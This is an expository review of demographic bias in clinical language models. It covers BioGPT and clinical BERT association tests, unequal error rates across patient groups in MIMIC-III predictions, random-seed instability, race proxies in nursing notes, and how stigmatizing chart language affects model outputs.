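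Comparing whole sentences brings back the problem of common words. Suppose that after "The," BioGPT gives "man" a probability of 0.004 and "woman" 0.002, and that it gives "has diabetes" a probability of 0.0001 after "The man" and 0.00015 after "The woman." Multiplying the steps gives

"man has diabetes": 0.004 × 0.0001 = 0.0000004

"woman has diabetes": 0.002 × 0.00015 = 0.0000003

The sentence about the man wins, although the model considers diabetes more likely for the woman.

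The contrasting attributes partly solve this. A model that always preferred the sentence about a man would make the stereotyped choice for every attribute assigned to men and the anti-stereotyped choice for every attribute assigned to women, so it would score 50. A general preference for one group therefore won't be mistaken for a stereotype. But if the preference is strong enough, the model will look fair even when it links a group to an attribute, because the link will never change which sentence it prefers.

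Kocielnik and colleagues chart each model's score but don't discuss BioGPT's in their written results. They mention Bio-ClinicalBERT there only to note that ChatGPT's sentences gave it a bias estimate 1.5% lower than handwritten templates did. Across all ten models, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.45. With so few models, a correlation this size could easily arise by chance, so BioGPT's rank may depend on which kind of sentence is used.

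Kocielnik and colleagues inspected 1,500 of the generated sentences and found problems in 19.1%, such as a sentence that denied the link it was supposed to express. In one medical example, ChatGPT had to use the phrase "neglect treatment," meant to describe patients who neglect their own care. It wrote, "The Hispanic patient complained of neglect-treatment from the hospital staff." A model that gave this sentence a higher probability when the patient was Hispanic would be associating Hispanic patients with poor care from hospitals, but the score would count this as the stereotype that Hispanic patients neglect their own care.

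Kocielnik and colleagues recommend their tool as a first filter and advise against using it as the only measure of bias. They caution that a model's stereotype score may not predict its behavior after it is trained for a task.

### Tests still missing for BioGPT

Tests of larger biomedical models have been more practical. *CLIMB* (2024) changed the sex, ethnicity or insurance of patients in cases given to BioMistral, a model about 20 times the size of BioGPT, and measured how many of the correct diagnoses it still found. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on BioGPT, or to have checked whether a classifier built on it makes more errors for one group of patients than for another.

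A better association test would compare a disease's probability after "a man with" and after "a woman with", so that the result would not depend on how common the words "man" and "woman" are. This test would be fairly easy to run and could be repeated with many wordings. Researchers could also count the same phrases in the PubMed abstracts that BioGPT learned from, which anyone can search, to find out whether the model copies or amplifies the pattern.

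## Unequal error rates in clinical prediction

A performance gap is the difference between two patient groups in a classifier's rate of correct or positive predictions. To measure one, researchers need records of patients with known outcomes, which association tests don't require. But they learn about errors that could harm patients, such as missing a sick patient or flagging a healthy one.

### Three gaps and the base rates behind them

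A classifier's predictions fall into four categories. True positives (TP) are sick patients it flags, and false negatives (FN) are sick patients it misses. False positives (FP) are healthy patients it flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients it leaves alone. Zhang and colleagues used these counts to define three gaps between groups 1 and 2, where N is the number of patients in a group:

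parity gap = (TP₁ + FP₁) / N₁ − (TP₂ + FP₂) / N₂

recall gap = TP₁ / (TP₁ + FN₁) − TP₂ / (TP₂ + FN₂)

specificity gap = TN₁ / (TN₁ + FP₁) − TN₂ / (TN₂ + FP₂)

The parity gap compares how often the classifier flags patients in each group, sick or not. The recall gap compares the share of sick patients it flags, and the specificity gap compares the share of healthy patients it does not flag. A classifier with no parity gap satisfies demographic parity. One with no recall gap satisfies equality of opportunity, and one with neither a recall gap nor a specificity gap satisfies equalized odds.

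In this invented example, each group has 100 patients. The classifier flags patients who score above a threshold, and the last column shows group B again with a lower threshold.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Sick and flagged (TP) | 32 | 16 | 18 |
| Sick and missed (FN) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Healthy and flagged (FP) | 6 | 8 | 20 |
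| Healthy and left alone (TN) | 54 | 72 | 60 |
| Share flagged | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 84% | 67% | 47% |

At first the classifier has the same recall and specificity in both groups, but its flag rate is 14 percentage points higher in group A because patients in that group are twice as likely to be sick. Lowering the threshold for group B closes this parity gap but opens a 10-point gap in recall and a 15-point gap in specificity.

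No choice of threshold avoids this conflict. If b is a group's base rate, then

share flagged = b × recall + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)

and when recall and specificity are equal in both groups,

parity gap = (b₁ − b₂) × (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if recall and specificity add up to 1, as they do for a classifier that flags people at random. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about 38% of men and 26% of women have coronary heart disease. (Their appendix lists these two figures the other way round, but only this order gives the overall rate of 32.7%.) If a classifier had 80% recall and 80% specificity in both sexes, the share of men it flags would therefore be about 7 percentage points higher than the share of women.

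In a large study of clinical risk models, Pfohl (2020) found that penalizing differences between groups during training worsened the models' performance and made their predicted risks more accurate for some groups than for others.

Zhang and colleagues gave the recall gap priority for two reasons. The first is that hospitals would probably use such classifiers to help with diagnosis, where missing a sick patient usually does more harm than a false alarm. The second, which doesn't support their choice, is that a useless classifier that never flags anyone has no specificity gap, because its specificity is perfect in every group. That classifier has no recall gap either, because its recall is zero in every group.

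Whether missed cases or false alarms matter more depends on what happens after a model flags a patient. If the patient gets a cheap blood test, missed cases are the main concern, but if the patient gets a risky treatment, false alarms may be worse. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, therefore determines which gap in error rates between groups matters for each of three clinical decisions already in use.

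### Fifty-seven predictions from intensive-care notes

Zhang and colleagues measured the three gaps on 57 tasks, using the same clinical BERT whose template scores had shifted toward men. One task was to predict death in the hospital. The other 56 covered 25 disease groups plus "any acute," "any chronic" and "any disease," each predicted once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. The correct answers came from billing codes, so a disease the hospital never recorded counted as absent.

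They split the notes into pieces of up to 512 tokens and had the frozen BERT turn each piece into an embedding. To this they added the patient's age and three standard scores of how ill the patient was at admission. A small neural network then gave a probability for each piece, and a formula combined the n pieces:

P = (highest probability + average probability × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Here c is a number tuned for each task. The prediction depends mostly on the highest-scoring piece of text for a patient with few notes, and mostly on the average score for a patient with many. This alone may cause different error rates between groups whose records differ in length.

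To find out which gaps were larger than chance would explain, the researchers resampled the test set 1,000 times and recalculated each gap every time. They called a gap significant if the middle 95% of the results excluded zero. Even if no real gaps existed, about 3 of 57 tasks would pass this test, so in an appendix they apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests.

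The table shows the number of tasks with a significant recall gap, with the share favoring the named group in parentheses. The last column comes from *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers* (Amir, van de Meent and Wallace, 2021), which repeated 29 of the tasks 100 times, changing only the random seed used in training.

| Patients | Of 57 tasks | After correction | Of 29 tasks, average of 100 repeats |
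|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 (62%) | 6 (30%) | 3.0 (68%) |
| English speakers | 7 (29%) | 1 (100%) | 3.1 (50%) |
| White | 4 (75%) | 0 | 2.5 (93%) |
| Black | 5 (20%) | 2 (0%) | 3.8 (38%) |
| Hispanic | 7 (0%) | 7 (0%) | 5.1 (8%) |
| Asian | 8 (62%) | 6 (50%) | 6.1 (54%) |
| Race recorded as "other" | 10 (0%) | 10 (0%) | 10.0 (6%) |
| Medicare | 33 (85%) | 35 (83%) | 15.0 (94%) |
| Private insurance | 15 (7%) | 12 (8%) | 7.1 (10%) |
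| Medicaid | 20 (20%) | 19 (16%) | 9.0 (9%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recall favors the majority group, except by language, where five of the seven significant gaps favored patients who did not speak English. The evidence for sex is weak, because eight of 13 gaps favored men, and 13 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Only one language gap remains significant after correction, and it favors English speakers. The evidence for Hispanic patients and for insurance is much stronger.

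The corrected counts are only approximate, because some are impossible. The count for Medicare rises from 33 to 35 after correction, but a correction can only remove significant results, not add them. The figure of 30% is also impossible, because it does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of six.

For race and insurance, Zhang and colleagues compared each group with the group that differed from it most. Picking the largest of several noisy differences makes a significant result more likely. The seven gaps for Hispanic patients therefore show only that at least one other group had higher recall in each of those tasks. Many comparisons may involve patients whose race the hospital recorded as "other," a mixed and poorly labeled category for which the classifiers did badly.

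The other two gaps help explain the results for Hispanic patients. The classifiers flagged them less often in all 18 tasks with a significant parity gap and had higher specificity for them in all 20 tasks with a significant specificity gap. These patients therefore tended to get lower scores whether or not they were sick. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Black and Hispanic patients' lower use of health care might be responsible. A lower rate of recorded disease could produce the same pattern.

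The differences between men and women don't follow that pattern. The classifiers flagged women more often in 16 of the 25 tasks with significant parity gaps, and had higher specificity for men in 16 of the 20 tasks with significant specificity gaps. The evidence that healthy women got more false alarms is therefore stronger than the evidence that sick women were missed. Amir and colleagues' repeats support this, with an average of 9.5 significant specificity gaps in 29 tasks, about 77% favoring men. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make any single disease harder to predict.

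### Age and illness in the insurance result

The largest gaps involve Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. Most of the diseases on the list are more common in older patients, so a model with access to a patient's age will give them higher scores. If the same threshold applies to everyone, the classifier will detect a larger share of the sick patients on Medicare and also flag a larger share of the healthy ones by mistake.

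The results fit this account closely. Medicare patients had higher recall in 85% of the tasks with a significant recall gap, and the classifiers flagged them more often in 92% of the tasks with a significant parity gap. But they had higher specificity in only 6% of the tasks with a significant specificity gap. If the classifiers had simply been better at classifying Medicare patients, specificity should have been higher for them as well.

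A model can have high recall for older patients and still be poor at telling which of them are sick. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* audited a model that predicts death within 30 days for patients in MIMIC-IV. The audit measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who died in that period above a random patient who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or over, who had the highest death rate, at 17.1%.

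Zhang and colleagues gave their classifiers age and severity scores as inputs, but this doesn't hold them constant when comparing groups. It may even widen the recall gap, because the model can use age to raise older patients' predicted scores. Matching patients on both would be fairer, but most older Americans have Medicare, so there might be few suitable patients to match them with.

Comparing patients on private insurance with those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, is more useful for assessing bias related to poverty, because neither group is mainly elderly. The published counts can't show how these two groups differ, because each group was compared with whichever group differed from it most, which was probably Medicare in both cases.

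### How random seeds move the gaps

Resampling the test set shows how much a gap depends on which patients are in the set, but not how much retraining the classifier would change it. Training involves random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples, that are determined by a number called the seed.

Amir and colleagues trained classifiers with 1,000 pairs of random seeds, with one seed in each pair setting the initial weights and the other setting the order of the training data. They used the same hospital data and test patients as Zhang and colleagues to predict death and the 25 disease groups. Each classifier was a single layer on top of a BERT model. The paper cites both models called ClinicalBERT, but it describes a model trained on scientific literature and clinical notes, which fits Bio-ClinicalBERT.

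The researchers then kept only the seeds whose overall AUC on validation data was within 0.01 of the best. A developer would have no reason to prefer one of these classifiers to another, yet their results for particular groups differed widely, most of all for minorities. Choosing seeds for fairness didn't help, because in most tasks a classifier that treated groups evenly on the validation data was little or no more likely to do so on the test data.

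Much of this instability comes from small group sizes. The test set for the disease tasks contained 3,552 white patients but only 159 Hispanic and 95 Asian patients. About 7% of patients had shock, a dangerous drop in blood flow. If the rate was similar in every group, only about 11 Hispanic and 7 Asian test patients had it, and missing one more case would lower recall by about 9 percentage points for Hispanic patients or 14 for Asian patients. When Amir and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, the results for men and white patients became just as unstable.

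The researchers repeated 29 of the 57 tasks, those predicting death and those predicting diseases from the first note, with different random seeds to see which earlier findings depended on chance. If the gaps were spread evenly over all 57 tasks, about half of the original counts should reappear. The Medicare count comes close, with 15.0 significant recall gaps against an expected 16.8, and the count for Hispanic patients is higher than expected. For sex, there were only 3.0 gaps instead of 6.6, and the share favoring men had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between seeds, so one training run could easily suggest a strong advantage for men and the next a slight one for women.

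Other kinds of text show the same instability. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a toxic comment detector's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while its fairness gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* found that fairness varied by up to 12.6% even between runs with the same seed, data, software and hardware. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) calls group fairness measures unreliable for this reason. A gap from a single training run is therefore weak evidence, particularly for a small group.

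### Missed anxiety in girls and other newer studies

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Clinical-BigBird, a model for long clinical texts, to predict anxiety from notes at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. They matched each child who later received a diagnosis to one of the same age and sex who did not. Half the girls and half the boys therefore had anxiety, so base rates can't explain a difference in errors between the sexes.

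The model still did worse for adolescent girls than for boys, with 4% lower accuracy and a 9% higher rate of missed cases. If both figures are percentage points from the same test, false alarms must have been about equally common in both sexes, so almost all the extra errors were missed cases. The missed cases include only girls whom doctors had diagnosed. Any girls the doctors overlooked would count as healthy, so the model could be missing more girls than were counted.

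Ive and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the notes. Boys' notes were about 500 words longer on average than girls', and their wording differed, partly because boys and girls saw different specialists. The model read only the first 1,000 tokens or so of each patient's text, so its predictions depended heavily on what those tokens contained. The study is better evidence of a recall gap by sex than the MIMIC-III results, although it covers only one hospital and one condition.

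Results from other recent models are less consistent. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared four models that predict risk from notes. On MIMIC-IV, one favored men while the others tended to favor women. The model with the best AUC for most groups had an AUC of 50% for Asian patients, which is no better than guessing. A fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest minimum AUC across racial groups, at only 56.4%.

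Newer and larger models are not necessarily fairer than older methods. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, fine-tuned two Llama models to find COVID-19 symptoms in notes. A program based on handwritten rules and medical dictionaries generally did better across racial groups and both sexes. But only about 150 test patients had recorded demographics. The paper's percentages imply that about 30 were Black, 10 Asian and 6 Hispanic, so the racial comparison is weak evidence.

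Some records don't include race. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* used a program to guess ethnicity from patients' names in 11,576 test records. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes a real gap in error rates look smaller.

### Whether association measures predict performance gaps

Association tests would be more useful if they could predict such gaps before anyone trained a classifier. Researchers have compared many models to see whether those with stronger associations also have larger performance gaps. Almost all of this work used general models and tasks outside medicine.

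Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They deliberately increased or reduced the bias in embeddings from word2vec and fastText, two older programs like GloVe, either by changing which sentences the programs trained on or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. Each time, they measured the bias with WEAT and then trained a new system on the embeddings, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish.

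Across hundreds of trained systems, WEAT bias had no consistent relationship with gaps in recall and precision. For pronouns, stronger bias went with larger gaps when the embeddings came from word2vec, but not when they came from fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. The correlation for recall was positive with one method of changing the bias and negative with the other.

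A mismatch between the words in the WEAT lists and those in the test data may explain part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using WEAT word lists drawn from each task's test data. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even when WEAT showed no bias, the pronoun system's F1 still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

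Those results concern fixed embeddings, so BERT models must be tested separately. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. One of their association measures was Kurita and colleagues' log probability score, which the template tests on clinical BERT are based on. They fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, then measured how often each classifier wrongly flagged harmless text mentioning a particular group. For every measure, they calculated how much the results varied between groups, then correlated these variations across the models.

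| Correlation with the log probability score | Sex | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |

With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 in either direction to be statistically significant, and only the correlation of 0.73 does. The same score that seems to predict racial gaps in one classifier is negatively correlated with them in the toxic-comment classifier. StereoSet was no better at predicting stereotypes in generated text, with correlations of −0.32 for sex, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion.

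Cao and colleagues tried to make the measures agree more closely. Replacing pleasant and unpleasant words with harmless and toxic ones raised the correlation between an embedding test and toxicity in generated text about men and women from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of the other improvements were small.

The dataset used to measure the association also matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reexamined a measure that had correlated strongly with performance gaps when both were measured on the same dataset. When the association was measured on a different dataset, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the gaps. Clinical template tests use sentences that researchers write or adapt, so their scores may reveal little about a classifier applied to whole notes.

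Smaller and later studies report mixed results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five models to predict people's occupations from their biographies. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the gap between men and women, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less. With only five models, however, even a correlation of 0.85 could arise by chance. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites stronger links in models adapted through written instructions, but weak or negligible links after fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise concludes that earlier work had not shown significant transfer of bias through fine-tuning, which is the usual way to adapt BERT models.

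In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) found no correlation between association bias and empirical fairness across the most widely used language models, and argue that there is no reason to expect one. In medicine, for example, a model might associate depression strongly with women, but a classifier can identify depression without that association if the notes say "history of depression." Another model might lack the association and still miss more cases among girls because their notes are shorter.

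*The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (Sogancioglu and Kaya, 2022) is the closest thing to a clinical test, but it is small. It compared four sets of embeddings, including those of Bio-ClinicalBERT and BERT. The researchers measured whether words for depression lay closer to male or female words, then trained classifiers to recognize depression in MIMIC-III notes. Each of the 312 test notes appeared twice, once with its original pronouns and once with them swapped, so the male and female versions described identical illnesses.

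Bio-ClinicalBERT's embeddings placed depression closer to men, although doctors diagnose it more often in women. When Sogancioglu and Kaya removed the pronouns from the training notes, their main type of classifier missed fewer cases in whichever sex the embeddings placed closer to depression, for all four sets of embeddings. But with the pronouns left in, the classifier built on Bio-ClinicalBERT missed fewer cases in women, the opposite of what its embeddings would suggest. The training notes had evidently outweighed the association in the pretrained model.

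The size of the association did not predict the size of the gap in error rates between the sexes. With the pronouns removed, embeddings trained on news articles had less than half the association score of embeddings trained on PubMed (0.04 against 0.09) but a much larger gap. The lower of the two sexes' rates of missed cases was 36% of the higher one for the news embeddings, compared with 72% for the PubMed embeddings. Four sets of embeddings are too few to rule out a correlation, but a hospital choosing between these two by association score would have picked the classifier with the less equal error rates.

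## Race signals that remain in notes after race is removed

A model can still use race after words such as "Black" and "white" are deleted from the notes, because the remaining text contains proxies. These are words or patterns that indicate a patient's group without naming it. "Sickle" is a strong proxy, since most Americans with sickle-cell disease are Black. Most proxies are much weaker, but a model can combine hundreds of them.

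Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, found several weak proxies in nursing notes about married women in MIMIC-III. The phrase "family members" appears in the notes of 22% of the Black women and 14% of the white women, while "husband" appears for 50% and 64%. Suppose that 10% of these women are Black, and that one woman's notes mention "family members" but never "husband." If the two clues are independent, the odds that she is Black are

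(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.22 / 0.14) × (0.50 / 0.36) ≈ 0.24

which is a probability of about 20%. This calculation is not in the paper, but it shows how two ordinary phrases can double a model's estimate.

### Predicting race from nursing notes

Adam and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish Black patients from white patients using their nursing notes. They used 668,768 notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III, a Boston dataset, and about 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. About 10% of the Boston patients and 20% of the New York patients were Black.

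To decide what to delete, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict race from the unedited notes, then searched its most useful words for any that named a race. They deleted "African-American," "African," "Black," "Creole," "Caucasian" and "White." The New York notes still contained identifying details, so they also deleted area codes, neighborhoods and hospitals that revealed race, such as "Harlem."

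They then trained four models on the edited notes. Three used only the words in a patient's notes, not their order: a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word; XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees; and an ensemble of the two. The fourth was SciBERT, which they fine-tuned on the Boston notes only. They avoided Bio-ClinicalBERT because it had already been pretrained on MIMIC-III notes.

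The ensemble did best. Given one Black and one white patient, it would correctly distinguish them about 83% of the time in Boston (AUC 0.83) and 78% of the time in New York (AUC 0.78). An earlier attempt on MIMIC notes reached an AUC of only 0.62, but it put all non-white patients into one group.

Differences in disease rates explain only part of this. The ensemble's AUC was still 0.80 among Boston patients with diabetes and 0.82 among those with hypertension. If it had relied mainly on diabetes being more common in Black patients, it should have performed poorly when every patient had diabetes.

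Deleting more words helped only somewhat. Removing the common words about skin lowered the AUC in Boston from 0.83 to 0.76, and removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered it to 0.73. Further deletions would remove more of the medical content that makes the notes useful.

The test put SciBERT at a disadvantage, so the ensemble's lead doesn't show that BERT models are worse at detecting race. SciBERT has a 512-token limit, so it classified each note separately, and the researchers counted a patient as Black if it labeled any of their notes that way. Boston patients had about 24 notes each. If SciBERT mislabeled 5% of white patients' notes, and its errors were independent, about 71% of white patients with 24 notes would be counted as Black.

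### Medical, skin-related and subjective words

The weights in the logistic regression show which words gave race away. The table sorts some of them by type.

| Type | Pointing to a Black patient | Pointing to a white patient |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | "sickle," "asthma," "hypertension," "obese" | "hypothyroidism," "anxiety" |
| Skin-related | "mongolian" | "reddened," "ecchymotic" (bruised), "pale," "ruddy," "rash" |
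| Family and background | "members" (as in "family members"), "baptist," "bible" | "husband," "spouse," "russian," "kosher" |
| Subjective | "difficult," "demanding" | |

Many of the medical words reflect real differences in how common a condition is between racial groups, as with sickle-cell disease and asthma. But doctors underdiagnose anxiety disorders in Black patients, so the link between "anxiety" and white patients may come partly from unequal diagnosis.

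"Mongolian" had by far the largest weight in Boston. It probably refers to Mongolian spots, bluish birthmarks most common in babies with darker skin, and about 20% of the Boston patients were infants. The skin words that point to white patients are more worrying, because nurses should record redness, bruising and paleness in every patient. These signs can be harder to see on darker skin, and dermatology textbooks contain few pictures of it. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing skin damage in Black patients, though word counts alone can't establish this. If they are right, a model that predicts skin injuries from the notes would underestimate the risk for Black patients, and deleting the word "Black" would not help.

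Subjective words are hard to interpret without their context. In Boston, "difficult" appears in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of white patients. Part of the gap comes from "difficult stick," meaning a patient whose veins are hard to reach with a needle, which appears for 2.4% of Black patients and 1.1% of white patients. "Very difficult" is also more common for Black patients (4.9% against 3.9%), but it can describe a task as well as a person. "Demanding," which is more clearly a judgment, appears for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients in New York.

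SciBERT seems to have learned to associate some subjective descriptions with race. It classified the patient in one note about a mother's visit as Black, but as white when the researchers added that the mother was "loving and caring." They saw this in several notes but don't report how often it happened.

### Forty-two physicians and the same notes

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to read ten edited notes from Boston, half of them about Black patients, and guess each patient's race. The physicians were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They identified 70% of the white patients but only 37% of the Black patients, which suggests they tended to guess "white" when unsure. They called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea," they were right only 40% of the time.

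Adam and colleagues' survey of physicians doesn't support their conclusion that models can detect race where human experts can't. The ten notes they chose included four that their model had classified correctly, four it had classified incorrectly, and two for which its prediction was uncertain. With random guesses on those two, the model would have scored about 50% on the same notes, no better than the physicians. The ensemble's AUC of 0.83 also came from using all the notes from a patient's stay, while the physicians judged single notes.

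The survey shows that physicians rarely feel able to tell a patient's race from a note with race removed. A physician who checks which words influenced a model's prediction might therefore not recognize a proxy for race among them.

### A simulated treatment gap

Detecting race does no harm by itself. To find out whether proxies could carry past discrimination into a model's advice, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and invented treatment decisions:

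1. They took the edited notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults from MIMIC-III.
2. They gave a random half of the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain. The condition was equally common in both groups.
3. They assigned the treatment less often to Black patients with the condition. With a 10-point gap, for example, 80% of eligible white patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received it.
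4. They trained a logistic regression to predict who received the treatment from the notes and the presence of the condition.
5. They compared its recommendations for Black and white patients it had not seen.

The model recommended the treatment less often for Black patients, though it never received their race. Averaged over 100 simulations, a 10-point gap in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10. The gaps in the recommendations were smaller probably because the model could not identify every patient's race.

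In the simulation, the researchers assigned the condition at random and based treatment only on condition and race, so the notes could help predict treatment only by revealing race. The consistent gap in recommendations must therefore have come from proxies for race in the notes. If the simulated treatment decisions had been fair, these proxies would have given the model no reason to treat the groups differently.

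The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in a hospital. Real notes describe symptoms that affect treatment, so a model might rely less on proxies. Half the simulated patients were Black, compared with about a tenth of the patients in the full Boston data. But the model learned weights for up to 54,432 words from only about 3,200 patients. With more data, it might have detected race better and reproduced more of the gap. The simulation also didn't include a BERT model.

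### Race signals inside newer models

Larger models also detect race from notes that rarely mention it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, ran two of Google's Gemma 2 models on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, only 4.3% of which stated the patient's race. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one idea. A single feature distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.72 in the 9-billion-parameter model.

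In both models, this feature responded to phrases such as "African American." In the smaller model it also responded to conditions more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The larger model showed similar associations.

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature for Black patients affects predictions by artificially strengthening it while the models judged from 500 hospital summaries whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features linked to white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason. But the feature for Black patients also responds to violence and incarceration, so strengthening it may have suggested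 violence directly. The result shows that the models link race with these ideas, but not how much of the increase is due to race alone.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, found a weaker signal when they tried to distinguish five racial groups instead of two. They trained classifiers to predict a patient's recorded race from a Llama model's embeddings of notes in MIMIC-IV. A classifier was right about 32% of the time when it used the average embedding of all the tokens and about 23% when it used only the last token's embedding, compared with 20% for random guessing.

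Short summaries of hospital stays also contain some information about race, so a hospital that gave a program only the summaries would still pass that information on. Liu, Qu and colleagues trained Bio-ClinicalBERT to predict race from such summaries, and it was right about 30% of the time, whether a clinician or the Llama model had written them.

### Doubting and stigmatizing language in patients' records

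Some proxies come from how clinicians write about patients. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients in a US health system for language that undermines a patient's credibility. Examples include "claims," "insists" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unreliable account of their own illness).

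They found such language in about 1.1% of notes about Black patients and 0.7% of notes about white patients. After they adjusted for age, sex, insurance, substance use, severe mental illness, hospital department and a few other factors, the odds were still 29% higher for Black patients. Praise such as "good historian" was less common in notes about Black patients (0.20%) than in notes about white patients (0.27%). But clinicians were less likely to describe Black patients as seeking drugs. "Poor historian" can also describe someone too confused or ill to answer, and the analysis did not adjust for dementia or how sick the patient was.

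*Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022) searched 40,113 notes from Chicago for words such as "noncompliant," "agitated" and "refused," and found at least one negative use for 8.2% of patients. The odds of having a negative description were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, after adjustment for insurance, other illnesses and similar factors.

Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, reanalyzed nearly the same notes and found that opioid use disorder had an effect 1.4 times as large as that of being Black. Negative words therefore signal other stigmas as well as race. But substance use doesn't explain away the racial difference, because the odds ratio rose slightly, to 2.88, when Sun and colleagues excluded patients with delirium, substance use or mental illness.

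Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is depend heavily on the definition. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found it in 2.5% of admission notes at one hospital, and the rate was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) found it in the records of 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of white patients admitted to give birth. The second study's definition covers language that puts the clinician in charge, including "received patient awake and alert," which many readers would consider neutral. Black patients in that study also had more positive language in their records.

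### What models do with this language

The MIMIC-III notes used to train Bio-ClinicalBERT also contain such language. In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched them for 33 terms and found at least one in 24.2% of notes about Black patients and 22.4% of notes about white patients. These rates are high partly because the list includes "compliant" and "adherent," which can be praise, and "compliance," which in intensive care can refer to how stiff the lungs are. The racial difference is so small that finding one of these terms in a note is weak evidence of the patient's race. Differences by insurance are larger. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) reports that uninsured patients in MIMIC-III had 2.12 times as many stigmatizing labels per chart as privately insured patients, and 4.94 times as many expressions of doubt.

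Even a poor proxy for race can affect a model's errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model with a BERT-like design to predict death from notes written in the first 24 hours of intensive care. Its F1 score was 64.1 for white patients and 61.1 for Black patients. When they removed the stigmatizing language from the training data and retrained the model, the gap almost vanished, with scores of 63.8 and 63.7. With notes from the whole stay, the original gap was only 0.7 points. The researchers report one result for each version, without a range across random seeds. Amir and colleagues found that retraining alone can move such gaps considerably, so the improvement could be partly due to chance.

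Stigmatizing language can also harm a patient without revealing race. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented cases of sickle-cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They wrote each case both in neutral language and in language that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient, keeping test results and vital signs the same. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence had a significant effect across the models, and more sentences had a larger effect.

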